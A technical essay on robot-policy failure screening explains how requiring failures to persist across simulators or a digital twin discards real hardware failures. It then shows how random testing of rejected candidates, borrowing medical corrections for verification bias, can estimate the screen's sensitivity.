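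The rigid bottle will not buckle whether or not the real one does, so the disagreement between simulators is not evidence of an artifact. If the policy succeeds in the rigid simulator 95% of the time in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.95, or 1, and the odds that the failure is real should not change. In the running example, those odds are divided by 7 when a failure does not persist. A team that uses the same ratio for every candidate will reject this kind of failure with unjustified confidence.

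Screening also tends to discard failures that involve soft contact, tight fits, glare and occasional slips. These are hard to simulate, so they are the cases where a robot trial would be most informative. A team could confirm nine out of ten of the candidates it tries on the robot and still know nothing about these weaknesses.

### How often a digital twin misses real failures

*SO-101 Bench* (Hickok, 2026) compared individual episodes in simulation and on hardware. Hickok built a digital twin of the SO-101, a low-cost robot arm, and reproduced 45 simulated layouts on a real table. Five policies attempted each layout once in the twin and once on the robot. Four were learned policies trained on simulated demonstrations. The fifth was an agent in which the language model GPT-6.1 Sol writes code to control the arm and leaves grasping to Galaxea 0.5, one of the learned policies.

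The robot failed in 146 of the 225 episodes. It also failed in the twin in 89 of these, so a screen that required failure in the twin would have rejected the other 57 real failures, or 39%. Hickok's success counts and agreement rates give the breakdown by policy.

| Policy | Failures on the robot | Successes in the twin among these | Share the screen would reject |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol with Galaxea 0.5 | 16 | 10 | 63% |
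| Galaxea 0.5 | 21 | 11 | 52% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 34 | 17 | 50% |
| π0.5 | 37 | 15 | 41% |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 38 | 4 | 11% |

The better a policy performed on the robot, the larger the share of its real failures that the twin missed. This is partly because MolmoAct2-SO101, the weakest policy, failed in 34 of its 45 simulated episodes, so most of its real failures were bound to coincide with a simulated one. But a team searching for rare failures usually has a capable policy, and the twin missed more than half of the two best policies' real failures.

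Chance explains some of the 57 misses, since each policy attempted each layout only once in each setting. However, chance should produce disagreements in both directions, and only ten episodes failed in the twin but succeeded on the robot. The layouts did not come from a search for failures, so the share could differ for candidates that did.

Hickok attributes much of the low real success on one group of tasks to a plastic bin that was far lighter than the simulated one. An episode fails if the bin moves more than 1.3 centimeters. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all nine simulated episodes but in only three of nine on the robot. Five of the agent's 16 real failures involved knocking the bin. If a search in a simulator with the correct mass had found these failures, a second test in Hickok's twin would have rejected them. Weighing the bin would have avoided the problem, but screening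 discards other real failures for reasons that are harder to measure.

### Physics that only one engine models

Some failures, such as the buckling bottle, depend on physics missing from some simulators. Another occurs when a policy pushes a sponge into a narrow tray. A real sponge bulges sideways and catches on the edge, whereas a rigid block of the same size slides in. Hickok's twin treats every object as rigid, so it could not confirm either failure.

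The rope-routing comparison described earlier provides some evidence that screening can discard failures that the more accurate simulator reproduces. The simulator built for soft objects tracked real success rates far better than Isaac Lab did, but a screen that required failure in both would have rejected any candidate that did not fail in Isaac Lab.

Simulators can also miss physics in the robot itself. *RoboDojo* lists motor delays, calibration errors, and small movement errors that accumulate during a task among the factors that are difficult to capture fully in simulation. If only one simulator includes the delay before a motor responds, a failure caused by that delay, such as an arm overshooting and knocking over a cup, will appear only in that simulator.

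The team can reduce these losses by writing down the suspected cause of each failure and counting only the results from simulators that model that cause. For the sponge, the team would ignore a rigid-body simulator's result. This takes an engineer's time, and the engineer must decide which simulators count before seeing the second simulator's result, because afterward it is easy to find an excuse for every disagreement.

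### Failures confined to a narrow range

Suppose a robot plugs in a connector that jams only if it is tilted by 2 to 3 degrees and the friction coefficient is above 0.5. The team does not know the real values, so it samples tilts from −5 to 5 degrees and coefficients from 0.2 to 0.6. The connector jams in 10% × 25%, or 2.5%, of these combinations, so any screen that requires failure in most runs will discard this failure. But if the real fixture always holds the connector at 2.5 degrees and the real coefficient is 0.55, the connector will jam every time.

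Narrower, measured ranges are the best protection against discarding real failures, as with the slipping bottle in the section on contact parameters. If the team can't measure the ranges, it can look at where the failures occur. One jam in 40 runs reveals little, but if ten more runs near the same tilt and friction all jam, the failure is consistent within a small region. The team can then measure the tilt on the real fixture, which takes much less work than a full trial.

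In driving research, Sorokin and colleagues avoided such regions by using a classifier to skip borderline roads. With the classifier, the average number of failures confirmed in all three simulators rose from 4.1 to 8.3 per search for the network TCP but barely changed for ViT. Nobody drove a real car on the skipped roads, so we don't know how many real failures the classifier missed.

### Appearance effects that only one renderer shows

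A polished metal mug can reflect the approaching gripper. If the policy mistakes the reflection for the edge of the mug, it will close the fingers in the wrong place. A renderer that traces reflections can reproduce this mistake, but a simpler renderer draws a plain gray mug, which the policy grasps without difficulty. A screen that requires the policy to fail with both renderers would discard this failure.

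A renderer can understate how much texture affects a robot policy. In experiments by Li and colleagues, changing the table's texture affected one version of RT-1 far more on the real robot than in simulation, so many real failures caused by texture would not have recurred in the simulated images.

Sorokin and colleagues also describe a disagreement between simulators that may have a visual cause. On short road segments followed by a left turn, the network DAVE-2 sometimes drove into the left lane in BeamNG but stayed in its own lane in Donkey. In Donkey and Udacity, TCP similarly cut straight across a short left turn toward the road beyond. The researchers suggest that the network sees the next segment and treats it as a direct continuation of the road. If so, the weakness is in the network and could also appear on a real road, but their rule counts these failures as invalid.

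### Intermittent failures

Suppose a policy drops a jar in 30% of attempts, both on the robot and in an accurate simulator. The screen runs the policy with five seeds and requires failure with at least four of them. The probability of passing is

5 × 0.3⁴ × 0.7 + 0.3⁵ = 0.031

so this screen discards the failure about 97% of the time, even though a robot that handles 1,000 jars a day would drop 300 of them. If the rule requires only one failure in five, the probability of passing is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%.

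The table shows how several rules treat scenes in which the policy fails in 5%, 30% or 90% of runs.

| Rule | Scene fails in 5% of runs | 30% of runs | 90% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 of 5 | 23% | 83% | Over 99% |
| At least 2 of 5 | 2% | 47% | Over 99% |
| At least 4 of 5 | Under 0.1% | 3.1% | 92% |
| All 5 | Under 0.1% | 0.2% | 59% |
| At least 4 of 20 | 2% | 89% | Over 99% |

The one-in-five rule keeps most intermittent failures but also passes nearly a quarter of the scenes that fail in only 5% of runs. Requiring four failures in 20 runs keeps more of the intermittent failures and passes fewer of the rarely failing scenes, but it needs 15 more simulations per candidate. For 100 candidates, that is 1,500 more simulations, or about 40 minutes at the rate Kim reported, though a large policy could take much longer.

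Adding a second simulator makes a strict rule even harder to pass. If the jar must fall with four of five seeds in each of two simulators, a failure that occurs in 30% of runs passes about once in a thousand times. Sorokin and colleagues, whose own rule required failure in every validation run, expect such a threshold to be harder to reach with more diverse simulators, and they suggest adjusting it to the number of simulators.

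Requiring the same type of failure can also make frequent failures look rare. If a policy fails in 60% of runs, half the time by missing the jar and half the time by dropping it, each type occurs in only 30% of runs. A four-of-five rule would pass the candidate 34% of the time if any failure counted, but only about 6% if all four had to be the same type. In a separate experiment, Hickok compared a GR00T policy trained and tested in the real world with one trained and tested in simulation. When both failed at a placing or moving task, they failed in the same way only 47% of the time. The policies were different and the objects were not in identical positions, so a single policy's failures would probably match more often between simulation and the real world.

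### Why these losses go unmeasured

A screen's sensitivity is the share of real failures it passes. In the original example, the three real failures that the screen rejects never get a trial. Every real failure in the team's records has therefore passed the screen, so the sensitivity appears to be 100%. The records would look the same if the screen had rejected 30 real failures.

Medical researchers call this problem verification bias, which occurs when a screening test's result determines who receives the definitive test. Men with low levels of a prostate cancer marker, for example, rarely have a biopsy, so doctors do not learn how many of them have cancer. Begg and Greenes published a correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, explain it with an invented group of 500 patients.

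| Scan result | Patients | Biopsied | Cancer found | Estimated cancers in the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 100 × 50/75 = 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 400 × 5/40 = 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, 50 of the 55 with cancer had an abnormal scan, which suggests a sensitivity of 91%. But doctors biopsied 75% of patients with abnormal scans and only 10% of those with normal ones. Scaling each group up to its full size gives an estimated 117 cancers, 67 of them in patients with abnormal scans, for a sensitivity of 57%. This correction assumes that only the scan result influenced who had a biopsy. If doctors had chosen patients with normal scans because of worrying symptoms, the cancer rate among those biopsied (5 in 40) would not represent the rest.

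Researchers have often overlooked verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 investigations from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had unrecognized verification bias. Another review found the bias in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals. The problem is worse for a robot screen whose rejects never get a trial, because there are no results from the rejects to scale up.

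### Testing a random sample of rejects

The remedy is to try some rejected candidates on the robot, choosing them at random. If the team tests a fraction *q* of the rejects and *r* of them prove real, it has lost an estimated *r*/*q* real failures. If it also confirms *a* real failures among the candidates that passed, the estimated sensitivity is

*a* / (*a* + *r*/*q*)

In the example, the screen passes 27 real failures and rejects 52 candidates. If the team tests 13 of the rejects, or one in four, and finds one real failure, that failure represents four among all the rejects. The estimated sensitivity is then 27/(27 + 4), or 87%, compared with a true value of 90%.

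That estimate is close partly by luck. A sample of 13 has a 41% chance of including none of the three real failures, which would give an estimate of 100%. If it included two, the estimate would be 77%. With one real failure in the sample, the 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 96%.

Cronin and Vickers emphasize that the correction is unstable when few missed cases are found. They cite a study of a cervical cancer test that found no missed cases and so reported a corrected sensitivity of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%. A much larger study of a heart test found 32 missed cases, and changing that number to 25 or 40 would have moved the sensitivity by only three percentage points.

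A robot team is unlikely to find 32 rejected real failures, but it can combine the results of several searches. After four searches like the one in the example, it would have tested 52 of 208 rejects. If three of those 52 were real failures, the estimated sensitivity would be 108/(108 + 12), or 90%, with an interval of about 78% to 96%. This interval is narrow enough to show that the screen is not discarding half of the real failures. The team should not combine searches if it has substantially changed the screen or the policy between them.

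The sample does not have to include the same share of every group. *Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* extends the correction to a breast cancer test that can return "suspect" as well as positive or negative. A candidate on which two simulators disagree is similar to a suspect result. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* describes the correction for three screening tests at once, which would suit a screen with several simulators.

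Suppose two tests both flag 31 candidate failures, disagree on 35 and both reject another 35. The team tries all 31 on the robot and finds 24 real failures. It then tests 14 of the disputed candidates, or 40%, and finds two real failures, which implies about five among all 35. It also tests seven of the candidates that both tests rejected, or 20%, and finds none. Requiring both tests to flag a candidate therefore has an estimated sensitivity of 24/(24 + 5), or 83%. This estimate counts no real failures among the candidates both tests rejected, which is uncertain, because if five of those 35 were real, a sample of seven would miss all of them 30% of the time.

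This method requires 21 additional hardware tests. Each test also needs several attempts, because a single attempt would fail to reveal the dropped jar 70% of the time.

### How a team can lose fewer real failures

A strict screen can still make sense when robot time is scarce. In the example with two tests, a team with room for 30 candidates would confirm about 24 real failures by choosing only candidates on which both tests agreed. The expected number is lower for any other choice. A looser screen may still be worthwhile because some of the discarded failures may be more serious, or the team may learn something from them that it cannot learn from the easily simulated ones.

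The team can report each candidate's failure rate in every simulator instead of a pass or fail. Multiplying the rates, as Biagiola and colleagues did, penalizes intermittent failures. A scene that fails in 30% of runs in both simulators scores 0.09, slightly less than one that fails in 90% of runs in one simulator and 11% in the other. Using the lower of the two rates would give scores of 0.30 and 0.11, which ranks the intermittent failure first. Biagiola and colleagues use the minimum in this way to measure how far the car strays from its lane. Estimating failure rates requires more simulation than recording a pass or fail, and even 20 runs give an imprecise estimate, since six failures are consistent with a true rate from about 15% to 52%. Someone still has to decide which candidates to try.

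The team could reserve six of its 30 places in the robot trials for candidates on which the simulators disagree. About five of these 35 candidates are real failures, so six chosen at random have a 63% chance of including at least one. The expected number of confirmed failures would fall from about 24 to 20. The team could fill half of the six places at random, to estimate how many real failures screening discards, and use the rest for failures that only one simulator can represent. MultiSim can also search specifically for disagreements, and Sorokin and colleagues recommend doing so to investigate their causes.

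For each rejected candidate, the team should save the scene, seeds, policy version, simulator settings and reason for rejection. The team can then rerun the candidates when someone repairs the engine or corrects a parameter, such as the mass of Hickok's bin. It should also rerun old successes, because repairs can turn them into failures, as Zhou and colleagues found when they removed the ejections. Storage and computing cost little, but someone has to keep old scenes working as the software changes. If the policy has also changed, a success on the rerun may be due to the new policy rather than the repair.

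**A team can relax the threshold for severe harms.** It might require a dropped sponge to persist in both engines before a hardware test, but require a failure that could injure someone to occur in only one. Suppose three of ten severe candidates are real. With the pass rates used throughout, the strict rule would pass an average of 2.4 real failures and 0.6 artifacts, and the relaxed rule would pass 3.0 real failures and 3.6 artifacts. The relaxed rule would add about 3.5 hardware tests to recover half a real failure, or six to seven tests for each one recovered. The cost rule for robot trials determines whether that is worthwhile, and the team must also pay for padding, replicas or other protection during the tests.

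*MANIGUARD* supports a lower threshold because some of the same unsafe behavior occurred in simulation and on hardware at very different rates. In the fixed cabinet scene, one policy violated the safety rules in 40% of simulated runs and 70% of real ones. A rule that required at least six failures in ten simulated runs would have discarded this failure 83% of the time.

Lowering the screening threshold cannot catch harm that never appears in simulation. The simulated clutter runs had no safety violations, so even a rule that kept every candidate with at least one simulated violation would have missed all 57 violations that occurred on the robot.
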